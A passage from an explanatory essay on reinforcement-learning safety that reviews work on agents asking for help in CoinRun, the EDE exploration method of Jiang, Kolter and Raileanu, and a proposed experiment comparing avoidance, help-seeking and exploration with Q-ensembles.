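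Asking for help always worked better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than the agent's own timing. Asking when an anomaly detector flagged unusual images or activity in the agent's network worked only as well as asking at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from the expert's actions rather than the agent's choice of when to ask.

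Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a controller on the test levels to decide when to ask. It far outperformed every other method. With access to the images, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the first agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.

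They did not test an ensemble. If separately trained networks all leave the coin out of their features, they will agree when it moves, so a Q-ensemble would not ask for help where Cohen and Hutter's agent would. But separate networks might also keep different features, as the mazes with the green line suggest, and their disagreement could then give an earlier warning than one agent's hesitation.

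### Visiting uncertain states in training

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue that an agent should seek out uncertain states during training rather than avoid them, because it may end up in those states later, in an environment where it has to perform.

The simplest example is a five-by-five grid with the goal in one corner. In training, the agent always started in a neighbouring corner and could reach the goal by going straight along one edge. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent stored its values in a table, so it could not generalise from one cell to another. One version explored by taking occasional random actions, and the other received a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Both soon found the best route in training, but over 100 runs only the agent with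 the bonus reliably found the best route in the test. The direct route in training covers just 5 of the 25 cells, and an agent that avoided the other 20 would not learn their values.

For larger tasks, Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). Its networks share most of their layers, and each predicts a distribution of returns. The agent adds an exploration bonus to each action's value, equal to a multiple of the networks' epistemic standard deviation.

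Limiting the exploration bonus to uncertainty that more visits can reduce matters when an agent trains on many levels. The same image can have different values in different levels, and the agent may not know which level it is in, so some uncertainty remains however often it sees the image. EDE, which limits its bonus this way, reached almost three times the median score of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends, on unseen levels of Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. The bonus of Chen and colleagues, which rewards both reducible and irreducible uncertainty, did worse than an ordinary deep Q-network.

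This is strong evidence against using a penalty throughout training when mistakes do no harm, as in a simulator. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Jiang and colleagues measured scores, not catastrophes. A designer could combine the two approaches by rewarding uncertainty in the simulator and penalising it after deployment. Because the agent would have explored more widely in the simulator, the penalty would then restrain it unnecessarily in fewer states.

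Exploration can remove only uncertainty that data from the training levels can resolve. If the coin in CoinRun is always beside the wall during training, an agent could visit every part of every level and still have no data on whether it should prefer the coin or the wall.

### An experiment to compare avoidance, help and exploration

A researcher could compare these responses in a simulated game with two kinds of danger, one that strikes on the next step and one that strikes several steps after the mistake. She would train Q-ensembles on 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, some with a bonus for disagreement, some with a penalty and some with neither. After training, each ensemble would act in four ways:

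- It would take the action with the highest mean value.
- It would subtract λ times the standard deviation, with an action available that ends the episode for a small, known reward.
- It would ask an expert for help when disagreement was high.
- It would stop or ask at random moments, as often as the cautious versions did.

The test levels would include ordinary unseen layouts, a new hazard, a harmless change of colours and a coin that had moved. For each group, she would record catastrophes, returns and the number of requests or early stops. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in catastrophes from 10% to 8%, she would need about 3,200 test levels for each version. She would also need several separately trained ensembles, since a single one could do well by chance.

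The most informative comparison is with the random versions. If stopping on disagreement prevented more catastrophes than stopping equally often at random, the networks' caution would have carried over. If asking on disagreement did better still and kept more of the reward, an agent with a mentor available should ask instead of stopping. If ensembles trained with the bonus had as few catastrophes without a penalty as the others had with one, exploration would be the best answer. In the levels with a moved coin, she could also check whether disagreement rose before the agent passed the coin. If it did not, responses that rely on disagreement could not be expected to correct the networks' shared wrong goal in time.
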